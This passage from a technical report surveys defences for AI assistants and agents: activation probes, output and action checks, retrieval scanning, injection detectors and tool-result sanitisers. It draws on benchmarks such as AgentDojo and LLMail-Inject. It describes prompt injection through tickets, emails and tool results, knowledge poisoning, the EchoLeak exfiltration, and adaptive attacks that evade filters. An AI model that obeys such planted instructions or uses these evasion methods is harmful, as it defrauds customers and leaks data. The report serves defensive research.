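The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

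When training a probe to work during an answer, the researchers average the scores of neighbouring tokens, because a single odd token can produce a high score. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful answer often begins harmlessly, so they give the most weight to the tokens at which the probe is most confident of harm. This avoids penalising the probe for treating a harmless opening as harmless.

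On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two text-reading classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier each detect signs of harm that the other misses.

In the final system, the probe follows every exchange and escalates it if the score exceeds a threshold. A separate classifier then reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

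final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For example, if the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. If the classifier gives −3 instead, the final score is −0.25. The classifier can therefore outweigh a positive (suspicious) probe score, but only if its own score is negative enough.

Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about 50 in every 100,000.

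| System | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Computing (older pair = 100) | Production queries refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

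Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to computing if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This roughly fits the other figures, because if the older pair added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. The match can only be approximate because the figures come from different models. The separate classifier also needs the same computing whichever model it is used with, so its share would be larger for a model that needs less computing.

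The 0.05% covers every flagged query, including any that the system was right to flag, although Anthropic describes it as refusals of harmless queries. The 87% drop that Anthropic reports from the original system is relative to the 0.38-point rise in the 2025 sample. Against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design in production, the drop is about a third. The final system also flags slightly more queries than the exchange classifier refused.

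A company that uses a model through an API normally receives only text, so it can't add its own probe. To use probes, it would have to run an open model itself or rely on the provider's. An exchange check needs only the conversation, which the company already has.

### Where probes do well and badly

Google also uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for help with cyberattacks. It tested only prompts, so its results don't measure output checks, but they show how a probe can be combined with a larger model. The system clears an exchange if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to a language model if the score falls in between. This cascade used the language model for about 8% of cases and made fewer errors than the language model alone, though the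 margins of error were wide. A similar cascade cost about one-fiftieth as much as running the language model on everything.

Probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. A few harmful lines can have little effect on the average score of a long document, so Kramár and colleagues built probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead. These did better on long texts, but their methods did little to stop attackers who adapted to the defence.

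Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe on long sessions with agents, including the agents' replies and tool calls. They trained it for Reflection AI's model Beam on more than a million labelled passages. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages at a setting chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, detected 72.7%.

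Labelling individual passages matters for any check that reads both sides of a conversation. If a customer asks for a threatening letter and the assistant declines, a check that reacts to the request could block the refusal. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe to flag the harmful request and let the harmless reply through. In matched comparisons, probes trained this way located harm more accurately than probes trained with one label per conversation.

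The probe did worse than other methods on some tests. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although the two methods processed the sessions differently. Text-reading classifiers also did better than the probe on single requests at low false positive rates. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacking program had no chance to adapt to the probe.

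Alfano and colleagues also measured the effect of releasing each token only after the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, the typical wait for the first text rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8% less text per second. Running the probe on its own processor, in addition to the model's four, reduced that loss to 0.6%. The probe still slows the system more than one would expect from counting its arithmetic operations. But it lets the application hold back unchecked text with an added wait of about a tenth of a second, while a check on the complete answer may take several seconds.

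### Harm done before the reply

A more basic limit is that an output check can't undo actions the assistant has already taken. If the fraudster's ticket has led to a refund on the wrong order, even a perfect check could only stop the shop from announcing it. The same is true if the assistant has emailed a customer's address to a stranger, since that email isn't part of the final reply.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, nevertheless argues for placing one check just before the reply. It presents a family of small models that judge an agent's behaviour. The system records everything the agent does, holds back the draft reply and gives the record to one of these models. If the model judges the record unsafe, the system blocks the reply.

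One argument for checking just before the reply is that it adds less delay. A long task can involve dozens or even hundreds of tool calls, and the delay from checking after each one would add up, while a check before the reply runs once. It is also practical, because the common agent frameworks all let developers insert a check there, though they differ in what other points they offer. The complete record can also reveal a pattern that no single step does. Looking up an order, changing its email address and issuing a refund might each be normal, but the sequence suggests fraud.

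All three points are sound, but none of them makes the check happen earlier. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges that a check at this stage can prevent harm only if the harm occurs through the final reply, so its evaluation uses only cases it classes as preventable at that point. It keeps just 35 cases from one benchmark, CIK-Bench, because many of the original attacks do their damage before the final reply.

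| Benchmark | What makes a reply unsafe | No check | AgentDoG 1.5 | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | Reports a harmful financial action as complete | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| AgentHazard, one category | Reveals hidden instructions or technical details | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench, selected cases | Reveals private or dangerous content | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 32 of 35 |

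The numbers show how many unsafe replies still reached the user. The AgentDoG model in the table has four billion parameters, the learned values that determine a model's behaviour. It did clearly better than the other two classifiers on AgentHazard, where the harm is a leak in the reply, so blocking the reply prevents it. Llama Guard did about as well as AgentDoG on CIK-Bench.

ClawSafety is a less convincing test of prevention. It counts a reply as unsafe if the reply reports that a harmful financial action is complete. If the report is true, blocking it doesn't recover the money and could make matters worse, because the user might not learn about the payment. The fall from nine unsafe replies to three therefore measures how many reports the check stopped, not whether it prevented any financial losses.

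The results include no false positive rate, so they don't measure how many honest customers would have their answers blocked. A check that blocked every reply would score zero in every row of the table.

The four-billion-parameter judging model in *AgentDoG 1.5* also takes roughly eight to ten seconds to finish its output. The paper emphasises that the model starts to respond in under a second, but it writes an analysis along with its verdict, averaging between 377 and 493 tokens at about 0.02 seconds each. That delay may be acceptable after a long research task, but a customer asking about a kettle would notice it.

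A late check can still limit the damage if it alerts staff as well as blocking the reply. Staff might cancel a refund before the bank completes it, or warn the customer whose address leaked. A late check is also early enough to prevent harm that exists only in the text, such as the threatening letter. For irreversible payments, the shop needs to check the proposed action before the tool runs.

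## How can retrieved documents be checked?

An action check can stop the fraudster's refund at the last moment, but the shop may also be able to catch the planted instruction before the model reads it. Such an instruction can enter through the knowledge base, the collection of documents the assistant searches before it answers. A retrieval check can look for it there.

### How an old ticket misleads the assistant

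Suppose the shop copies closed support tickets into its knowledge base so the assistant can reuse staff's earlier answers. A fraudster files a ticket about a late refund. Most of it is an ordinary complaint, but one paragraph tells the assistant to send anyone with a refund question to an outside web page to confirm their card details. Staff answer the complaint and close the ticket, and the shop's software adds it to the index.

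Weeks later, another customer asks how long refunds take. The input check reads only this question and correctly lets it through. The retriever finds the five passages closest to the question, including the fraudster's ticket, because it is also about refunds. The application pastes all five into the prompt, so the model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the fraudster's paragraph in one stream of text. It may then tell the customer to visit the page.

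A planted ticket can also do damage for longer than a jailbreak, which normally affects only the attacker's own conversation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that malicious content inserted before retrieval can persist across queries and sessions. The ticket could mislead every customer who asks about refunds until someone removes it.

Security researchers at Aim Labs found a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. An outsider could email an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email alongside internal documents and put confidential data in its reply, in a form that the employee's software then sent to the attacker without the employee clicking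 on anything.

Microsoft already had a classifier for planted instructions, but it missed the email because the email was worded like a request to its human recipient. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in early 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that May. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### Checking at indexing, at fetching or in the finished prompt

The shop can scan each passage once, before any customer can retrieve it. Suppose the knowledge base holds 100,000 passages, and the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day using five passages each. A check at fetching time would scan

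10,000 × 5 = 50,000 passages a day,

so scanning the whole index once takes as much work as two days of scanning at fetching time. After that, the shop only needs to scan new and edited passages. Even if it rescanned the entire index every week, it would scan about 14,300 passages a day, less than a third of the fetching-time load. No customer is waiting, so the shop can use a slower and more accurate model and have staff review what it flags. Live tool results don't allow this, because they don't exist until the tool runs.

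A check that runs when passages are fetched can avoid much of the repeated work by storing its result for each passage, but it has to discard that result whenever the passage or the detector changes.

The simplest way for an indexing check to fail is for a document to change after the check. If a manufacturer updates its kettle manual after the shop has approved it, the approval doesn't cover the new text. The shop can scan every new version, but only if every route into the index triggers the scan. A bulk import that skips the scan may add unchecked text without anyone noticing.

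Attack methods also change after the scan. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of altering a product description so that a shopping assistant would recommend the product. Their pipeline searched the catalogue, had a language model reorder the results and passed the top five to the model that wrote the answer. When they altered products that had ranked tenth, about a fifth of the descriptions dropped out at the search step, often because the added text made them a poorer match for the question.

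The two most effective attack methods still got the product into the assistant's top three recommendations about 47% and 54% of the time. Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, caught almost none of these attacks, but it caught most of the cruder ones that told the model to ignore its task. After Yin and colleagues trained it further on attacked and clean documents from 104 shopping queries, it caught nearly all of the attacks.

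A shop that had scanned its index with the original detector would still have the altered descriptions in it. The shop would need to rescan the whole index after the detector was updated, whereas a check at fetching time would use the new version immediately. The retrained detector was tested on the same seven methods it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that it would catch other methods.

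An indexing check that reads one passage at a time also can't detect harm that arises only when a search brings passages together. One article might say that large refunds need a reference code, and another might name an outside website as the place to get codes. Each could pass the check on its own. A check at retrieval time can read all the retrieved passages together, but it then has to find a small problem in a longer text.

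The last opportunity comes when the application assembles the full prompt. A check can then compare the passages with the customer's question, and the application can mark which text comes from outsiders, as Microsoft's spotlighting does. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes two versions of spotlighting that are lighter than the re-encoding Foundry uses. One puts random markers before and after the document, and the other inserts a special character between its words. In both, the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

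In a small test, marking off a document's text in the prompt worked better than filtering. *ResumeShield* (2026) used 104 résumés, 72 of which contained planted instructions for an AI recruiter. Three filters together still let 16.7% of the attacks succeed. Marking off the résumé text stopped every attack, even without filters.

Attackers who can try repeatedly do much better against marking. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to plant instructions in the inbox of an AI email assistant. In one scenario, contestants had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it to them. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, 53% of the teams that tried to beat spotlighting eventually succeeded.

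### How well detectors find planted instructions

Microsoft's Prompt Shields includes a classifier that checks documents for text meant to make the model falsify information, collect or delete data, commit fraud or spread malware. In Microsoft's examples, an email that apologises for a late reply and includes a link is harmless, while a document with instructions for the assistant to announce a security breach on the company blog is an attack.

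The *Prompt Shields* documentation lists eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested the models, and warns that quality may vary in others. It also warns that the tool can miss attacks and flag legitimate text, but gives no rates for either. The email contest provides some rates, because Microsoft helped to run it and included Prompt Shields among the defences.

The contest drew 839 participants and more than 460,000 attempts. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the detector and make the assistant send a specified message. Between the two phases, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Afterwards, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on every attack that had made the assistant use its email tool.

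| Detector | Phase 1 attacks caught (of 25,323) | Phase 2 attacks caught (of 3,688) | Ordinary emails flagged (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, two versions | 60.4% and 67.8% | 42.5% and 48.7% | 0% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

TaskTracker is a probe that compares a model's activations before and after the model reads the email. The last column comes from a separate run on real emails from the energy company Enron, and the thresholds may have differed between the runs.

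Prompt Shields missed between 32% and 40% of the attacks in phase 1, depending on the version, and over half in phase 2. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 checks, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean up to about 150 wrongly flagged passages a day at the shop's fetching-time load. Microsoft continually updates the classifier, so today's version may perform differently.

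The shop's fraudster would probably have a harder time than the contestants, who knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which stage had failed. Teams that beat Prompt Shields in phase 1 failed an average of 89 times first, compared with 506 times for teams that beat the language-model judge. Disguising an attack also made it less effective. In phase 1, about 19% of the emails that a detector flagged would have made the assistant use its email tool, but only 4% of the unflagged ones did.

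Text classifiers have trouble with email because ordinary emails are full of instructions. One successful attack read like a message from a stressed colleague who needed a confirmation sent and promised pizza in return. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a detector should consider whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, and whether the action is part of what the user asked for. A detector that reads a passage at indexing time can consider the addressee, but it can't compare the action with the user's request, which doesn't exist yet.

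Contracts pose the same difficulty, since they consist largely of statements about what each side must do. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven downloadable detectors on contracts, including some they had altered to mislead an AI reviewer. On 683 unaltered contracts from their company, Ivo AI, four of the detectors wrongly flagged more than 60%, and the worst flagged 92%. A contract counted as flagged if any of its sections triggered the detector, which gave long contracts many chances to cause a false alarm.

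Other detectors rarely raised false alarms but missed the attacks. ProtectAI's first version flagged three of four blunt planted commands when it scanned them alone. When Heimann and colleagues placed those three commands in contracts, it flagged only 2% of the resulting contracts because the surrounding legal text diluted the signal. Scanning shorter passages could help, but one of the other detectors raised far more false alarms on short fragments, so developers have to test the passage length along with the detector.

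General-purpose language models did much better. Heimann and colleagues built a cascade in which Claude Haiku 4.5 read every contract and Claude Opus 4.8 reread whatever Haiku flagged. The cascade caught 90% of the planted review instructions with no false alarms on clean contracts, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus on every contract. Haiku wrongly flagged 80% of the contracts containing a harmless instruction to an AI system, but Opus corrected all of those mistakes.

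The shop's knowledge base also contains many harmless commands, such as instructions in a manual to ignore a flashing light and hold down the reset button. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), combined defences interfered with 5.7% of harmless retrievals, mostly when the text resembled instructions, as technical documentation often does. At that rate, the defences would interfere with about 570 of the shop's 10,000 daily questions.

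Even at a much lower false positive rate, false alarms can outnumber real attacks, because attacks are rare. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore argues that developers should judge detectors by how many attacks they catch at a 1% false positive rate. For the retrained detector in Yin and colleagues' test, about 3% of flags were wrong when half the documents were attacks, and about 29% were wrong when one in ten was an attack.

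Suppose that ten of the shop's 100,000 passages contain planted instructions, and that a detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 1,000 harmless passages along with the nine attacks. At indexing time, staff can work through that list once and restore the harmless passages. At fetching time, if the errors are independent, the share of questions that lose at least one harmless passage is

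1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%,

or about 490 questions every day. This favours a thorough scan at indexing time, with a check at fetching time reserved for passages that have changed or that the latest detector hasn't read.

### How harmless passages can mislead a check

A developer can give the whole assembled prompt to the input check, so that one check covers both the question and the documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the check's verdict on the question. Five guardrail models judged each of 6,795 harmful queries twice, once alone and once with five passages that the query had retrieved from Wikipedia. Three of the models were versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two were OpenAI's open GPT-oss models. Since the passages were harmless, the verdict should have stayed the same.

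On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on queries, and in 72% of those changes the model passed a harmful query it had previously caught. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its verdicts changing and about 90% of those changes making it miss a harmful query. Out of 1,000 harmful queries, it would miss about 216 that it had caught before and catch about 24 that it had missed.

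She and her colleagues also tested the models as checks on answers. When they added the passages to the question but left the answer unchanged, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. They labelled 150 of these changes by hand and judged 64% of them to be for the worse.

A single passage caused much of the instability, and raising the number to ten usually added little. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, so the problem isn't limited to documents about the query's subject.

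The reason may be that encyclopedia text pushes the models towards a verdict of "safe" whatever the query. When the query was harmless, passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse, and false positives fell overall. The same push would make the models less likely to flag a customer's innocent question that sounds alarming, but also less likely to flag a request for a threatening letter.

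She and colleagues tried two remedies. Letting the larger GPT-oss model reason for longer lowered the rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points for queries and 1.5 for answers. Telling the models to ignore retrieved documents lowered the rate for three of the five models on queries and for all five on answers. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on queries were for the worse.

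The shop should therefore give each check only the text it needs. The input check should read the customer's message without the retrieved passages, and a separate injection check should read each passage by itself. A check for harmful answers needs the conversation and the reply, but usually not the help articles. Heimann and colleagues' results support this approach for injection detectors, which often missed a planted command when harmless text surrounded it. If the shop also wants to catch passages that are harmful only in combination, it should add a check that reads them together and keep the individual checks.

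### False documents that contain no command

Suppose someone adds a help article stating that customers have 90 days to return a kettle, when the real limit is 30. The article doesn't tell the assistant to do anything, so an injection detector has no command to find. Yet the assistant may repeat the false figure to every customer who asks. Researchers call this knowledge poisoning, and it is hard to detect from the text alone. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that the attacker can word a false document to be relevant, fluent and plausible.

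The same error can occur without an attacker. An old returns policy that nobody deleted has the same effect as a planted one, and a detector trained to recognise malicious writing would probably not flag it.

The damage a false document does depends heavily on how the application uses the documents it retrieves. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested four application designs with the same model, GPT-5-mini, on 921 factual questions. For each question, Korn planted one passage that gave a wrong answer and described other sources as outdated. An ordinary RAG system, which pastes ten passages into a single prompt, gave the planted answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the passage was added.

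The most resistant design, a recursive language model, adopted it in 24.4% of such cases. This design lets the model write code to inspect and compare a much larger body of text on the topic. Without poisoning, both systems answered about 92% of the questions correctly, so the resistance didn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

Comparing sources doesn't always work so well. In another of Korn's designs, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debated the answer. This system gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions even without poisoning, though Korn's version differed from the original in ways that may have contributed. Korn also used only questions for which the search had found a correct source. The model may have known some of the answers from its training, whereas it wouldn't know a small shop's returns policy.

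Other defences compare the passages before the model writes its final answer. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on how passages cluster, a filter for text typical of attacks and a language model that tests whether the passages are consistent. Against an attacker who reworded the poisoned passages to avoid the filter, adding the consistency test reduced successful attacks from 32% to 15%. The test also improved accuracy without an attack by 18 percentage points, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question. A document filter for web search in *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) added less than a second, so comparing passages need not take that long.

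*RAGuard* (2026) includes a test of how much the answer depends on each retrieved passage. The system answers the question with all the passages, then answers it again with each one left out in turn. With five passages, the system produces six answers instead of one. If the answer changes when one passage is missing, that passage has unusual influence and may be false. But a true passage can have the same influence. If only one help article gives a shop's returns period, removing it will change the answer even if the article is correct, so the shop needs some other reason to trust it.

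*RAGuard* also reports that its poisoned documents had almost no effect on a system that used keyword search. The attack exploited the numerical representations that most RAG systems search instead. Changing the search method may therefore stop a particular attack, but an attacker who expects keyword search can write documents designed to exploit it.

Comparisons also become less reliable if an attacker plants several false passages for the same question, as in the experiments in *Divide and Doubt* (2026). If three of the five retrieved passages falsely give 90 days, a system that uses the majority answer will return the wrong figure.

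### Controlling sources and checking answers against them

All these attacks require someone to get text into the knowledge base, so the shop can also limit who can add it. It could leave customers' tickets out of the index, or include only the replies that staff wrote. The fraudster's paragraph would then never reach a customer who asked about refunds, however well disguised, unless staff had quoted it. Microsoft calls such defences deterministic because they rule out a particular attack instead of making it less likely. The shop would lose some useful detail from the tickets, and would still depend on the manufacturers' manuals and its own staff to keep articles accurate.

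Where outside text is useful, the shop can record its provenance (who wrote each passage, when, and how it entered the index). The retriever can then rank the official returns policy above a customer's description of it, and staff who discover one planted ticket can find everything else submitted from the same account. Provenance also allows the application to keep sources separate. Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot should never have mixed emails from outside the company with internal documents in one prompt, and that strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Their recommendation is based on one incident and has no measured success rate, and they acknowledge that this restriction might cause an assistant to ignore some relevant information.

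A document from a trusted source can still be false. A manager's policy page may be outdated, and a fraudster who takes over a staff account can publish under a trusted name. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning to reduce false positives, but if someone compromised one of those sources, the shop would not scan the documents that came from it.

A grounding check runs after the model answers and compares the answer with the retrieved documents. Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* introduces one, called groundedness detection, to find invented material in a model's answers. Such a check could catch an answer that says 90 days when the help article says 30.

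This comparison doesn't catch the planted article. If the article gives 90 days and the assistant repeats that figure, the answer is fully grounded and should pass the check. It can also pass if the search returns both the real policy and the false one, because the false one supports it. The shop can reduce this risk by comparing any statement about refunds or returns with the current policy page alone, and by letting only a few named staff edit that page.

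## Can tool results be checked before an agent reads them?

The shop can control who edits its policy page, but not what appears on a courier's tracking page or in the note a customer types on an order. The assistant fetches this text live, so the shop can't scan it in advance and has to check each tool result as it arrives.

One bad tool result can steer everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose an agent opens a ticket, looks up an order and issues a refund. If the ticket contains an instruction to refund a different order, the agent may look up that order next, and the shop's database will return an accurate record. A check that missed the instruction in the ticket would find nothing wrong with the record.

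Checking at every step also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless results, and a single flag stops the task. If the errors are independent, the chance that a false alarm stops a task with 12 tool calls is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%.

A live check can take the customer's request into account, unlike a scan at indexing time. For example, a sentence about refunding order 731 looks much more suspicious if the customer asked about order 482.

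### Blocking, removing or extracting

Suppose a support ticket describes a cracked kettle and then includes an instruction to refund someone else's order. If a detector flags the ticket, the application can withhold all of it or stop the agent. Both options keep the planted instruction from reaching the model, but they also block the complaint that the assistant needs to read.

A sanitiser deletes the suspicious part of a tool result and passes on the rest. *CommandSans* (2025) describes one that works token by token and removes any instruction addressed to an AI system, whether or not it is malicious. It therefore doesn't have to classify an instruction as hostile or harmless in its context, which detectors often get wrong. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents, it cut the attack success rate from 34% to 3% without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed.

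A parser extracts the facts the task needs and discards everything else. For the kettle, those facts might be the order number, the delivery date and whether the item is damaged. The parser can do this without recognising an attack, but it has to anticipate which facts will matter.

An application can also give the agent the full text with a warning, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does when a probe flags a tool result.

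### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts in which an agent carries out 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Attackers' instructions sit in the emails, web pages and files that the agent reads along the way. Every user task in an environment runs with every attacker's goal in that environment, which gives

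(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security cases.

Ordinary code checks the accounts afterwards to determine whether, for example, money went to the attacker. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might mislead it too.

AgentDojo reports benign utility, attack success rate, and utility under attack, which is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects. A detector that stops the agent at the first sign of an attack can achieve a low attack success rate but also low utility under attack.

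In the original tests, which used GPT-4o, a detector from ProtectAI reduced the attack success rate to about 8%. But it aborted the agent whenever it flagged a result, and it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed significantly fewer tasks when there was no attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a tool filter, in which the model chooses the tools it will need before it reads any outside text. An agent asked to summarise emails can select the tool that reads them and leave out the one that sends them. The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It fails when one tool's result determines what the agent must do next, or when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the cases. The shop's assistant has the second problem, because it needs the refund tool to help honest customers.

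### Filters on both sides of a tool

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put one filter before the tool and one after it. Both are language models with a fixed prompt. The first, called the minimiser, reads the user's task and the arguments of the proposed call (the values the agent sends to the tool), then removes any data the tool doesn't need. In this report's terms, it is an action check that edits the call. The second, called the sanitiser, reads the user's task and the tool's result, then rewrites the result without any instructions unrelated to the task.

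They tested the filters on a later version of AgentDojo with 949 security cases. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| ProtectAI detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Minimiser | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Sanitiser | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Minimiser and sanitiser | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The detector stopped most attacks but halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The sanitiser stopped every attack, and the agent completed more tasks under attack with it than without it. The minimiser helped mainly against attempts to send private data out. Adding it to the sanitiser stopped no further attacks and lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by another 16 points.

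The minimiser was meant to remove data, but it lost utility by changing arguments that the tool needed. In one example, the agent tried to look up the prices of four hotels it had found, and the minimiser replaced them with four famous hotels. In another, it sent the invented names "Paris Hotel" and "London Hotel". If it changed an order number in the same way, the shop's assistant would look up the wrong order.

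The sanitiser's loss is harder to explain. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that went worse with the sanitiser in at least two of three runs. In seven, the sanitiser had kept the necessary information and the agent still made a mistake. In the other two, the sanitiser had deleted something the agent needed. The researchers therefore attribute most of the loss to ordinary variation in the agent. But their count leaves out tasks that went better with the sanitiser, so it can't show how much of the average drop is due to chance. A separate table in the paper puts the sanitiser's benign utility at about 68%, which suggests a larger loss.

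The paper also reports a false positive rate of zero for the sanitiser, but its appendix includes cases where it flagged clean results as unsafe, so the shop should expect the sanitiser to delete some clean results.

The sanitiser did better on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which the researchers added attacks. It again stopped every attack, and GPT-4o's benign utility rose from 52% to 59% with the sanitiser but fell to 7% with the detector.

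### Why the sanitiser scored 16% on another benchmark

On Agent Security Bench (ASB), attacks still succeeded 16% of the time with the same sanitiser, mostly because of how the test is designed. ASB gives the agent a tool controlled by the attacker, even if the agent didn't select it, and counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. Some of these tools do something harmless or return ordinary text, so the sanitiser has nothing to remove.

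Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed the test so that the agent chose its own tools from the full set, including the attacker's. The attack success rate against GPT-4o without any defence fell from about 70% to 9%, and with the sanitiser it was 2.6%. The change made less difference for the open model Llama 3.3 70B, where attacks still succeeded 53% of the time without a defence, so forced tools don't explain all of ASB's high scores.

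The researchers also found problems with the utility scores. ASB gives full marks to an agent that calls every available tool, even if it doesn't complete the task. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text replaced information that the task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have completed it. One task required the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the correct summary along with another message failed. After the researchers corrected such faults, the utility of GPT-4o without a defense rose from 61% to 72% under one of AgentDojo's attacks.

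Bhagwatkar and colleagues' most serious warning is that the benchmark attacks are weak, because many use fixed tags or stock phrases that a language model easily recognises. The sanitiser's perfect score on AgentDojo therefore shows only that it can remove familiar attacks, and the shop needs much more protection than that.

### Attacks adapted to the filter

To test this, the same researchers attacked the sanitiser in AgentDojo's Slack environment. They began with a standard attack, then tried less recognisable ones, and finally had a language model revise each failed attempt up to ten times using feedback from the defence.

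| Defence | Success with the standard attack | Success after all stages |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 75.5% |
| Sanitiser | 0% | 30% |

PromptArmor also uses a language model to find and delete planted instructions. The sanitiser did much better, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded in almost a third of cases. Rewriting can even help the attacker. In one example, the sanitiser turned an obscured instruction into plain English and passed it to the agent.

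The shop's fraudster wouldn't normally receive feedback from the filter. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker less help. A language model rewrites each planted text over six rounds, and its only feedback is how many times the text worked. It is told what kinds of defence exist but not which one it faces. The main tests cover ten defences and five models in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments.

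Two of the defences, PIGuard and a ProtectAI classifier, score each sentence of a tool result and delete the ones they flag. A third, DataFilter, is a language model that reads the user's request and rewrites the result, much as the sanitiser does. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the results were as follows:

| Defence | Benign utility | Success of the fixed attack | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
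| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |

A developer who tested PIGuard only with the fixed attack would have thought it was perfect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise concludes that static benchmarks alone can't show that a defence is robust. Adapted attacks did slightly worse than the fixed one against the undefended agent because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written texts, whereas a real attacker could use whichever worked better.

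PIGuard and the ProtectAI classifier reduced benign utility by a quarter to a half on all five models. DataFilter preserved almost all of GPT-4o-mini's benign utility but let a third of the adapted attacks succeed.

The filters did even worse on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks designed to test whether defences are practical. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of the benchmark's 60 ordinary tasks without a defence, 15 with PIGuard and only one with the ProtectAI classifier. Adapted attacks still succeeded about 15% of the time against PIGuard and 19% against ProtectAI.

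### Vague requests and more resistant models

A filter's success also depends on how much the user lets the outside text decide. A customer might ask the shop's assistant to refund £30 on order 482, or to do whatever the ticket says. In the second case, the assistant is supposed to take instructions from the ticket, so a planted refund request can look like part of the task.

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how precisely the user had specified them. On GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded against PIGuard in 17% of cases when the request gave the action and all its details, and in 54% when it left the action itself to the outside text. The 54% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 24 cases based on four tasks. The same general pattern appeared in two of AgentDyn's three environments.

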